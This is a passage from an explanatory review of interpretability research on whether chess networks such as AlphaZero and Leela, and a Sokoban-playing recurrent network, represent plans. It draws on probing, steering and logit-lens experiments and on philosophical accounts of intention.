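A direction in the network's activations that reliably separates good lines from bad ones may only track who is winning. The search chose the good line because it leads to better positions, and Schut and colleagues kept only pairs of lines with a clear difference in value or visits, so such a direction could satisfy the inequality at every ply. A direction for some lasting feature that improves White's chances could do the same. In the bishop puzzle, for example, a direction that represents a weakened pawn on h6 would score higher in AlphaZero's line soon after the first move. That direction would represent an evaluation of the position rather than a goal, as would one that detects the weak c-pawn after a minority attack.

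The teaching results are some evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that the vectors encode only a general sense of who is winning. Such a sense would apply to almost any position, so it would be odd if its prototypes were especially easy to learn from one another. The vectors that passed the filters probably encode something more specific. That could still be a kind of position in which certain moves tend to work, because neither the inequality nor the teaching test distinguishes a feature White is aiming for from one that merely accompanies good play.

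Steering, which here means adding a concept to the network's activations, could help separate them. The preprint tests steering on strategic puzzles as a check on the method, but the journal article selects its discovered concepts by teaching. Neither version shows that steering with the Qc1 concept makes AlphaZero begin the regrouping and continue it over several moves.

Later studies of chess networks have mostly gone back to analysing single positions. Lomasov and colleagues borrowed the sparse vectors but used them to detect human-labelled themes in one position at a time. The features Lin and colleagues catalogue in Leela concern things like captures, checks, mating threats and the squares a piece can reach.

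Some research that does not use the network's activations still contrasts good lines with bad ones. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write short programs that test a position for a motif, such as a trapped bishop or a dangerous passed pawn. They looked for motifs that hold in positions reached after Stockfish's best move but not after a weaker one. They state that this method does not test the engine's internal reasoning.

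Press and Golubev's controls are still useful here because they show how easily a contrast can pick up something irrelevant. In one example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the good positions from the bad ones perfectly but explains nothing. To expose such rules, Press and Golubev added "nearby negatives". They follow the good line for a while, replace a later move with a weaker one that loses the advantage, and check whether the motif disappears. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, on unseen good positions, bad positions and nearby negatives. Motifs that Anthropic's model Fable 5 proposed directly from a few examples scored 0.031 on average. The average rose to 0.296 when the model first built a general collection of motifs and then chose from it.

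Fifteen titled players preferred explanations from the second method 59.9 per cent of the time, though the margin of error includes an even split. The better motifs are still closer to evaluations than to goals, because the method accepts a motif only if it occurs more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Being ahead in material qualifies because it holds in 61.5 per cent of winning positions and 5.5 per cent of losing ones.

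Press and Golubev also describe 2026 work by Cui and colleagues that turns engine lines into written plans and tests whether people and language models can use them against different replies, which a fixed sequence of moves doesn't cover. Because the plans are written outside the engine, a reader's success with one shows that it is usable, but not that the engine had a plan.

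## What happens when a tactic and a positional preference favour different moves?

Leela's network represents some moves of a combination in advance, but it also has general preferences, such as keeping its king safe. The two can favour different moves when a position offers both a promising sacrifice and a sound, quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which an earlier layer of the network favours the winning move, usually a sacrifice, but the output favours another, usually a quiet move.

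### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues mainly use the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The usual version doesn't suit Leela because the network rescales its activations throughout, so a middle layer's activations differ in form from the output head's normal input. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, they therefore run the remaining layers with their contributions set to zero but keep the rescaling. Some researchers instead train a translator between the middle layers and the output head, but it learns to imitate the final output, which would have hidden the disagreements Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

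To check that the moves read off in this way were meaningful, the researchers ran a tournament between the input and the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each pair played 400 games from 200 openings. Strength rose unevenly, from an Elo rating of 351 for the input alone to 993 at layer 5 but only 1082 at layer 10. It then climbed to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at the output. The last layer alone adds 598 points, a lead with which a player normally scores about 97 per cent.

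The network's ranking of the moves also changes late. In 10,000 positions from games between computer programs, the middle layers' rankings had little correlation with the final ranking, and the correlation rose sharply only from about layer 12. The probabilities were about equally spread out at every layer, so the network reorders the moves near the end rather than gradually raising the probability of an early favourite.

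### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzle" for a puzzle whose correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. In one example, Black has a mate in two. The queen captures on f1 with check, White recaptures, and a rook mates on d1. The network instead retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black the equivalent of almost five pawns behind, according to Stockfish. The table compares this puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, which the network solves.

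| Layer | Elo rating | Knight to g6 (solved) | Queen takes f1 (forgotten) | Queen to c8 (played instead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 9.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 609 | 0.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 908 | 0.1% | 47.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 1030 | 10.8% | 51.8% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 1082 | 16.2% | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| 12 | 1356 | 53.1% | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 1670 | 33.2% | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 2268 | 70.7% | 5.8% | 37.0% |

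In the knight puzzle, a rook move that attacks Black's queen is the top choice from layer 4 to layer 8, and the knight sacrifice replaces it at layer 9. Both sacrifices become less favoured at layer 13, but only the knight sacrifice recovers. The queen capture was already the top choice at layer 0, long before the network could have computed the mate. Early layers tend to favour captures, so they may have picked the solution to some forgotten puzzles by chance.

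To study many such puzzles, the researchers filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, but kept the ones the network forgets. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones under the same filters, so forgetting is fairly common among puzzles of this kind.

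The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and ends in mate in 45.6 per cent. In 68.3 per cent, the network plays a quiet move instead. The high share of sacrifices is partly due to the filters, which require an obvious reply, often the capture of a sacrificed piece. The quiet moves are better evidence of caution, although most legal moves in most positions are quiet.

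The replacements are often reasonable moves. In one puzzle, Black can win the equivalent of about six pawns by giving up a rook. The network's probability for this move falls from 88 per cent at layer 10 to 12 per cent at the output, where two safe rook moves that keep the game level are more probable. Across the whole set, about two-thirds of the probability on wrong moves goes to moves that leave neither side more than two pawns ahead, so the network is usually giving up a win for a playable position.

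### Does look-ahead still work?

The look-ahead results for these puzzles resemble those for solved ones. In 85.9 per cent of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues could test, patching the square of the third ply did more damage than 95 per cent of patches to random squares. The probe was 79 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, zeroing the one weight in head L12H12 that links d1 to f1 lowered the capture's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The small probability that the capture still had therefore depended on information from the square where the rook would give mate.

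Finding look-ahead in a puzzle doesn't show that it produced the solution in the earlier layer. To test whether it did, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles with look-ahead where the right move still led at layer 13, and zeroed the same link. The right move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of them, against 9.8 per cent when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights instead. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. But in more than half of these puzzles, the network might have found the move by recognising a typical sacrifice.

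In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value head favours the position that follows the correct move. This does not show that the network could find the move itself, because the researchers had to play it on the board to get the forecast, which supplied one ply of look-ahead. The value head gives the solver an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent in the puzzle position and 75.6 per cent after the correct move.

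p.b. objected that a network which had seen a mate should forecast a near-certain win. Sandmann and colleagues found that the value head's forecast is close to an average of its forecasts for the positions one ply later, weighted by how likely the network is to play each move. For forgotten puzzles, that average is a 23.0 per cent chance of winning, close to the direct forecast of 21.6. A low forecast may therefore mean only that the network is unlikely to play the winning move. Even in the solved puzzles, the average forecast was only a 63 per cent chance of winning. These results weaken p.b.'s argument, but they don't show that the network had seen the mates in those composed problems.

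### Measuring a preference for safety

To find out what replaces the sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer favours moves that improve a given feature of the position. They used Stockfish's hand-written scores for the features and calculated

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here s is the current position, s_m is the position after the legal move m, c is one of Stockfish's scores (such as king safety), and π_ℓ(m) is the probability layer ℓ assigns to m. The sum runs over all legal moves. The result is the average change in c if the network sampled its move from layer ℓ's probabilities.

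Suppose a position allows only three moves. A sacrifice lowers the player's king-safety score by 20 hundredths of a pawn, a retreat raises it by 10, and a pawn push does not change it. If layer 10 gives these moves probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, its preference for king safety is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = −15. If the output gives them probabilities of 10, 70 and 20 per cent, the preference is −2 + 7 + 0 = +5. The preference rises by 20 from layer 10 to the output because most of the sacrifice's probability has moved to the retreat.

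The researchers applied this to the 10,000 positions from computer games and focused on four scores: each king's safety and each side's threats. Early and middle layers mostly favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11 on, the balance shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The same layers add most of the network's playing strength, so this shift probably helps in ordinary positions. The measurement alone can't show that the shift also makes the network drop winning sacrifices.

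### Steering towards aggression

To test for a causal link, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations directly. For each score and layer, they calculated which change in the activations would most increase the output's preference for that score, averaged over many positions and all 64 squares. This gave one direction v, a list of 768 numbers with a total length of 1. They then changed the activations h on every square to

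h′ = h + α · n · v

where n is the average length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

They tested this on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, of which the unsteered network solved 88.6 per cent. They chose the steering strength, α, on a random half of the puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 splits. The best intervention, at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats and raised the solve rate to 92.4 per cent. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the larger set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it. Steering in random directions helped much less.

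Puzzle solutions are often forcing, however, and steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards captures and checks. To check this, the researchers measured how well each Stockfish score distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Scores that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, but three of the four safety scores steered better than this relationship predicts.

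Another result supports the idea that caution in the last layers removes the solutions. Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. In the forgotten puzzles that layer 2 steering recovered, the right move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the final layer. Steering early did little to strengthen the middle layers' solution, so it seems to have worked mainly by weakening the late caution.

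### What training would have asked for

Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. On average, the search put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The policy head learns to match this search, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The most likely explanation for the network dropping these moves is that it learned a rule that works in most games, such as not giving up pieces for an uncertain attack, and applies it where it fails.

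In a real game, the search usually corrects the mistake. Leela finds the first move of 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles when it can evaluate only 8 positions, and 99.1 per cent when it can evaluate 2,048. The low probability that the policy head gives the correct move still slows the search, which visits low-probability moves less often. When the researchers took the move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the output, the program found the first move of 75.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles with 8 positions, but it did slightly worse on the solved puzzles.

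### Skill level and deeper layers

If tactics and positional play used different parts of a network, raising its playing level might affect them differently. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, from September 2026, comes close to testing this. It used a version of Maia-3 with eight layers, each with 16 attention heads. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so the study could raise its level of play from 700 to 2500 without changing its weights.

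At each level, the study ablated each head in turn and recorded how much the raw score of a chosen move changed. It then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the total effect of its heads. For example, if the total effect was 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 6, the average would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. For knight forks that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper from the lowest rating to the highest. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved by 0.52 to 0.55 layers.

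Quiet moves also came to depend on deeper layers, though less than knight forks did. Blunders shifted deeper too, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. How far ahead a puzzle requires looking didn't predict the size of the shift. Mates in one, two and three shifted by similar amounts, and sacrifices shifted no further than other moves in the same positions. The study therefore found a difference between knight forks and quiet moves, but not a general one between tactics and strategy. It defined quiet moves as the highest-scoring moves that attacked nothing new, whether or not they served a long-term purpose.

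### Why a preference for safety is not a plan

Forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead and general preferences can favour different moves within one network, and that the preferences can outweigh even a forced mate. These preferences resemble strategy in that they don't depend on one exact sequence of moves and they favour features that usually help later. A human player who sees a mate in two will almost always play it, whatever their plan was. The network has no comparable final step in which a line it has found decides the move. Its output reflects everything that raises or lowers a move's score.

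The preference that Sandmann and colleagues measured is also more tactical than the word "positional" suggests. Their strongest steering effect came from the opponent's threats, which include attacks on undefended pieces. Steering against the player's own king safety helped only in the last layers, where it raised the solve rate to at most 90.9 per cent. Puzzles with a forcing solution are also poorly suited to measuring preferences about pawn structure, because pawn structure rarely decides such positions.

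The formula measures effects only one ply ahead, which the researchers list as a limitation. In the minority attack, White's push to b4 doesn't immediately weaken a Black pawn, so the measured preference for damaging Black's pawns would be close to zero, even if a network made the push for that purpose. A preparatory move that briefly exposes White's position would count as a preference against safety.

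The steering results have a similar limit. The researchers added the same direction to every square in every position, so they changed a general tendency towards caution, whereas a plan to attack c6 would concern particular squares and pieces. Each puzzle also starts from a fresh position, so cautious choices across many puzzles don't show that the network would pursue one aim through a single game.

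Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements its preference for cautious moves, and that Stockfish's scores may not match the concepts the network uses. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the causal experiments on only one. They also can't tell whether the late override comes from chess, from Leela's unusual way of rescaling activations, or from something more general about neural networks.

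## What does a plan look like in a network where one has been found?

The evidence for a plan is much stronger in a network that plays Sokoban, a one-player puzzle, than in chess or Go networks, where nobody has shown one. Researchers can read a route from the Sokoban network's activations many steps before the network follows it, and when they change the route, the network's behaviour changes with it.

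### Sokoban and thinking time

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Most researchers use a version with four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area. A computer generates hundreds of thousands of levels, far too many to memorise.

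Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on these levels. A recurrent network carries activations over from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. This one has three layers, each of which stores a set of numbers for every square of the grid. Before each action, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The researchers gave it no search procedure and no model of how the game works, so it learned only from rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and from a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of test levels.

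Guez and colleagues then gave the trained network up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which it ran its usual computations on the same board but its actions had no effect. On harder levels, it did about 5 per cent better with the extra steps. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out as a grid, did not improve.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, using three criteria: solving unfamiliar levels, learning from relatively few examples, and benefiting from extra thinking time. But extra time could also help a network that had only learned good rules of thumb and needed a few more steps of computation to apply them, so researchers had to examine the network's internals to tell the two apart.

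### A map of arrows

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design. For each square, they probed the network for the direction from which the agent, the figure the network controls, would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

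Because "never" is right for most squares, a probe could be very accurate without finding any route. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). For the direction "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and R is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the four directions for the network's second layer.

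| What the probe sees | Agent's route | Boxes' routes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's activations, one square | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Network's activations, 3×3 squares | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| The board itself, one square | 0.00–0.23 | 0.00–0.31 |
| The board itself, 3×3 squares | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

The network's activations on a single square are nearly enough for a probe to predict which way a box will leave that square, but the visible surroundings are not. When the researchers drew all the probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets.

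The network's plan therefore looks like a map, on which an arrow shows where a box will go from a square but not when. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plan might be a list, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only a little better than probes given the board.

The map changes as the network computes. In one level, the first tick produced a short route for a box down a corridor to the central target. That route would have failed because the agent could not have got round the box in the corridor to push it further. Over the next ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues chose such examples by hand, but they also made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 levels and found that the map predicted its later behaviour steadily better over those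 steps.

### Editing the route

To test whether the network uses the map, Bush and colleagues edited it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. Normally the agent takes the short way. The researchers changed the activations g on chosen squares to

g′ = g + w

where w is the list of weights the probe uses to recognise a particular answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short way, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long way.

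With these edits in the third layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, and it pushed the box the long way 80.6 per cent of the time. With edits of similar size in random directions, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, so these edits partly just closed off the short way. But the researchers marked only the beginning of the long way, and the network produced the rest of the route.

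An experiment on another set of 200 levels comes close to the one Jenner wanted for chess, in which a researcher edits a future move and checks whether the present one changes. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to act at once, but most of them after some thinking steps. Bush and colleagues then gave it no thinking time and added an arrow that represented the agent stepping into the corridor later. In the second layer, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to solve the levels, which means that an arrow for a later step changed what the agent did with the first box.

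### Fifty steps ahead

These levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for the boxes' routes had an F1 score of 0.86, and it correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to a training level takes 30 steps. The 50-step figure shows how early an arrow appears on the map, but not that the network has worked out the next 50 actions in order.

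Editing was less reliable in these levels. Editing an arrow for a box changed the agent's action to match in 49.3 per cent of cases. The agent often did not follow edits that would have got a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own route worked only 7.1 per cent of the time, or 20.7 per cent by the more generous count. When the researchers stopped enforcing a worse route, the network usually formed and followed a better one.

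Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why thinking time helps. In the levels that the network solved only after six steps of waiting, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without the wait. The agent sometimes gains time without being forced to wait, by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. During these circles the map grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other levels. Six steps of forced waiting removed about three-quarters of the early circles, which suggests that most of them serve to give the network time to compute.

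### How the network draws a route

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced how the network builds the map. The network has 96 channels like those in Leela Zero. The researchers inspected them all and found that 59, which they call path channels, store routes. A high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right, so a researcher can read the route without training a probe.

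The network draws a route in four stages:

1. It places the first arrows next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Its convolutions extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path that has run into them and erase it. This gives another path the chance to grow.
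4. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

To check the third stage, the researchers made the negative values at one wall positive. The network then drew its route through the wall.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, then passes it to the short-term channel.

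The network also depends on remembering these routes from one step to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had kept from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Part of that gap comes from there being more path channels, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. Four other networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and connections.

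It is less clear whether this process counts as search. In 2024, the team reported with low confidence that the network does not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once and evaluated each one. The 2025 paper shows two routes for one box existing side by side until one suppresses the other, which is a limited kind of comparison. But the network does not seem to compare the routes' lengths. The researchers gave it two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to fill in, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. It normally prefers short routes simply because they join up first.

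### What the chess experiments lack

In Sokoban, researchers can read a whole route from the agent's network, change part of it, and see the agent follow the new route for the rest of the level. They can also identify the connections that extend the route. This rules out the possibility that the probes merely pick up what usually happens in similar positions. That objection still applies to much of the chess evidence, and nobody has made Leela change its present move by substituting a different future move in its network.

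The Sokoban results are strong partly because the game makes a plan easy to find inside the network. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares, and a convolution connects neighbouring squares, so the network can store the route in the same layout as the board. The steps of a minority attack in chess, such as a rook move to b1 and a pawn move to a4, do not form a path that a network could extend from one square to the next.

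### Why a route is not a strategic plan

Both research groups define a plan as a sequence of future actions, much as Schut and colleagues do. By a chess player's stricter standard, the Sokoban network's planning is closer to a very long calculation than to Seirawan's campaign against Tal's c-pawn.

Sokoban has no opponent, and every push has a deterministic effect. The position 50 steps from now depends only on what the agent does, so each arrow can be right or wrong. In chess, later positions also depend on the opponent's replies, so a network that represented one exact route that far ahead would usually be wrong, and a better network might not represent one at all.

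As a first step towards games with opponents, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the agent through a maze. They found little sign of a map covering the rest of the game. Probes did better when they covered only the next 16 steps, but still scored fairly low. The network seemed to plan paths towards a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and to revise large parts of them often. The researchers call these results very preliminary and suspect that their probes only approximate what the network represents. Still, the results are what one would expect if exact routes become less useful once something else on the board is moving.

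The Sokoban network has a memory that carries its map from one step to the next, whereas Leela's network starts afresh at every move. This difference may not matter much, because a network can form a plan without memory. Bush and colleagues also probed a Sokoban network with no memory and found similar maps, which improved from layer to layer within a single pass. The boxes' routes were clearest at about layer 10 of 24, and the agent's at about layer 16. In Sokoban, a network without memory will tend to arrive at the same route at every step, because only its own actions change the board. In chess, the opponent's reply could lead it to a different plan.

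The Sokoban network is somewhat flexible about routes. When Bush and colleagues made walls appear or disappear partway through a level, the network found new routes to the targets, and in other levels it changed which box would go to which target. But the targets are marked on the board and the purpose of the game is the same in every level, whereas in the minority attack White has to choose a target that doesn't exist yet.

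Deciding which box to work on, and when to leave it for another, is the part of Sokoban that most resembles strategy. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can explain how the network constructs each box's route, but not what determines when it switches between boxes.

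## Can play look planned when the network holds no plan?

The Sokoban network stores a route and then follows it, but a chess network might play a whole minority attack without storing a plan. If its evaluations are accurate enough, choosing the best-rated move on every turn could produce the same moves as following a plan.

### Strategy inside the evaluation

A value head trained on final results can reflect consequences far beyond any line the network could calculate. Training reduces the squared difference between forecast and result, which pushes the forecast toward the average result from similar positions. Suppose White wins a little more often after putting a rook on b1 in the Carlsbad structure. The forecast for that position will rise, even if the extra wins come from capturing a pawn forty plies later.

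A toy example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Ignore draws, and say that White wins 50 per cent of games if Black's pawns stay sound and 55 per cent if Black ends up with a weak pawn. If p is the chance that the weak pawn appears, White's winning chance is

v = 0.55p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.05p

Now suppose that each of the five steps of the minority attack adds 20 percentage points to p, after allowing for Black's usual replies.

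| Position | Chance of a weak pawn (p) | White's winning chance (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0% | 50% |
| After rook to b1 | 20% | 51% |
| After pawn to b4 | 40% | 52% |
| After pawn to a4 | 60% | 53% |
| After pawn to b5 | 80% | 54% |
| After pawn takes c6 | 100% | 55% |

A program that looks up the forecast after each legal move and plays the move with the highest one will carry out all five steps, as long as no other move gains more. It looks only one ply ahead, it has no goal, and nothing in its procedure refers to a weak pawn. It would also adapt to Black's replies. If Black takes the pawn on b5 and leaves d5 weak, moves that attack d5 will have the highest forecasts, so the program will play one of them.

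The example depends on very accurate forecasts. If the network's errors vary by two points from one move to the next, it will often choose a useless move that it overrates.

The forecast also rises steadily only if White sometimes abandons the attack. Once the program completes the attack every time, p is 100 per cent from the start, and the forecast is 55 per cent before the first step. From then on, wrong moves lower the forecast, while right moves leave it unchanged, as does any move that delays the attack without reducing White's chances. A program with perfect forecasts could therefore keep delaying the attack, unless the delay gave Black time to prepare.

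### Playing on evaluation alone

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a program much like the one in the toy example. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chance after every legal move. They trained transformers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The program plays the move with the highest predicted winning chance. With the largest network, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles.

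That network learned from Stockfish's searches, whereas the value heads of AlphaZero and Leela learned from the final results of games. Ruoss and colleagues entered both programs in the same tournament. The table lists their Elo ratings.

| Program | Policy head's top move | Move with the best forecast | With 400 rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
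| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |

Both AlphaZero and Leela played better when they chose moves using their forecasts than when they used their policy heads, so the forecasts contain much usable chess knowledge. Part of the advantage may come from trying every legal move, which is a one-ply search. A full search still added more than 400 points, so the forecasts are far from perfect.

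Later networks are stronger. On the same scale, the largest network in *Chessformer* reached 2374 with its policy head and 2466 with its forecasts. These numbers are hard to translate into human terms, because the network that scored 2895 against people on Lichess scored only 2299 against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls. They know of only five recorded games outside online blitz. Lin and colleagues report that the network won all five against a player rated above 2100.

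Miłosz and colleagues also trained the Chessformer network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its rating fell by 258 points. Much of the strength of a network without search must therefore come from something other than the tactics that puzzles test, though this need not be strategy. The rating might also have fallen because training on puzzles taught the network to sacrifice pieces in ordinary positions where the sacrifice doesn't work.

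### No memory between moves

Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela retrained to take only the current board as input, so it can't carry a plan over from earlier turns. Before retraining, they tried giving the original network a blank history, repeated copies of the current position, and invented histories. Its output usually changed little, though in some positions it changed a lot for reasons they could not identify. The retrained network matched the original on puzzles and in games between the two, so Leela evidently doesn't need to carry a plan from turn to turn to play at that level.

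Suppose two games reach the same position by different routes. In one, White has been preparing a minority attack, and in the other, an advance in the centre. The two players may well continue differently, but this network must give the same move probabilities in both games. It could still form a new plan on each turn, as the Sokoban network without memory does. The position helps, because with a rook on b1 behind a pawn on b4, pushing the pawn to b5 is already a natural move.

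Earlier positions help a network predict human moves. In *Chessformer*, Monroe and colleagues raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent by adding the previous seven positions to the input, and adding 31 gave no further gain. They mention players' plans as one possible reason. But the gain shrank steadily as ratings rose, even though stronger players presumably plan more. This may be because strong players' plans are easier to infer from the current position.

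Ruoss and colleagues describe a game in which their program's lack of memory caused trouble. A small version of the network could force mate in three moves with a knight check on h6, or in five with a knight check on d6. Both moves had forecasts in the top category, so the forecasts did not favour the faster mate, and the program played the slower one. On the next turn, it might have switched to another way of winning. Ruoss and colleagues call this "indecisiveness" and report that it sometimes keeps the program from winning a won game. To fix this, they let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all had forecasts above 99 per cent. The toy program would have the same problem if delaying the minority attack did no harm.

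### The queen that comes out early

People often describe chess programs as having aims. In a 1977 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer's criticism of a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase the queen around the board, but nothing in the program explicitly stated that aim.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a program could come to behave like this. It might have a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece and so, while running, set itself the goal of moving the queen. It might consider the least valuable pieces first and reject their moves as too timid, until only queen moves remain. Or it might fight for the centre so badly that good opponents leave it no way to protect its knights except with the queen, in which case, Cummins remarks,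 the goal is really the opponent's.

A network could play the minority attack for different reasons. It might represent a weak Black pawn on c6 as a goal. It might push the b-pawn because it rates every other move in that structure lower. Or it might push the pawn to gain space, and Black's usual replies might then create the weakness. The moves could be identical in all three cases, but only in the first would the network have the weak pawn as its goal.

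### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that having a plan involves more than having a goal at the moment of acting. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he writes that people "frequently settle in advance on plans for the future". Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans that shape later reasoning. A player who has decided on a minority attack still has to work out when to push each pawn, but can rule out moves that would spoil the attack.

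Plans of this kind must also last. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) explains Bratman's view that intentions should be appropriately resistant to change. This helps people because they have limited time and attention and can't reconsider everything at every step.

The toy program has no such commitment. It compares all its legal moves afresh on every turn, and would drop the minority attack after three steps if an attack on the king looked half a point better. A network like Leela also gains less from committing to a plan, because it does the same amount of computation on every move whether or not it reconsiders.

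A network that formed the same plan anew on each turn would be an intermediate case. Its goal would guide the current move but would not limit its choice of goal on the next turn, so it would not have a plan on Bratman's account. On the looser definition of a plan as a goal that guides a player's moves over many turns, it would have one as long as it kept arriving at the same goal.

### How commentators describe AlphaZero

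In *Game Changer*, a book analysing AlphaZero's games, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan (2019) conclude that AlphaZero plays like Garry Kasparov, according to a review by Keene (2019). It attacks, sacrifices material and seeks the initiative, while keeping its own king safe. In comments that DeepMind (2018) published, Sadler described how its pieces swarm around the enemy king "with purpose and power". Regan told ChessBase India that the book gives club players attacking ideas, such as advancing a rook's pawn to open a line towards the king.

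Other commentators attribute particular plans to AlphaZero. For example, the Delancey UK Schools' Chess Challenge's *game changer pawn sacrifices and knight manoeuvres* covers a game AlphaZero played with Black against Stockfish. AlphaZero moved a knight from c6 to e7 on its way towards White's king, and let Stockfish take the pawns on b7 and a6. The commentator writes that AlphaZero "has a plan for the knight".

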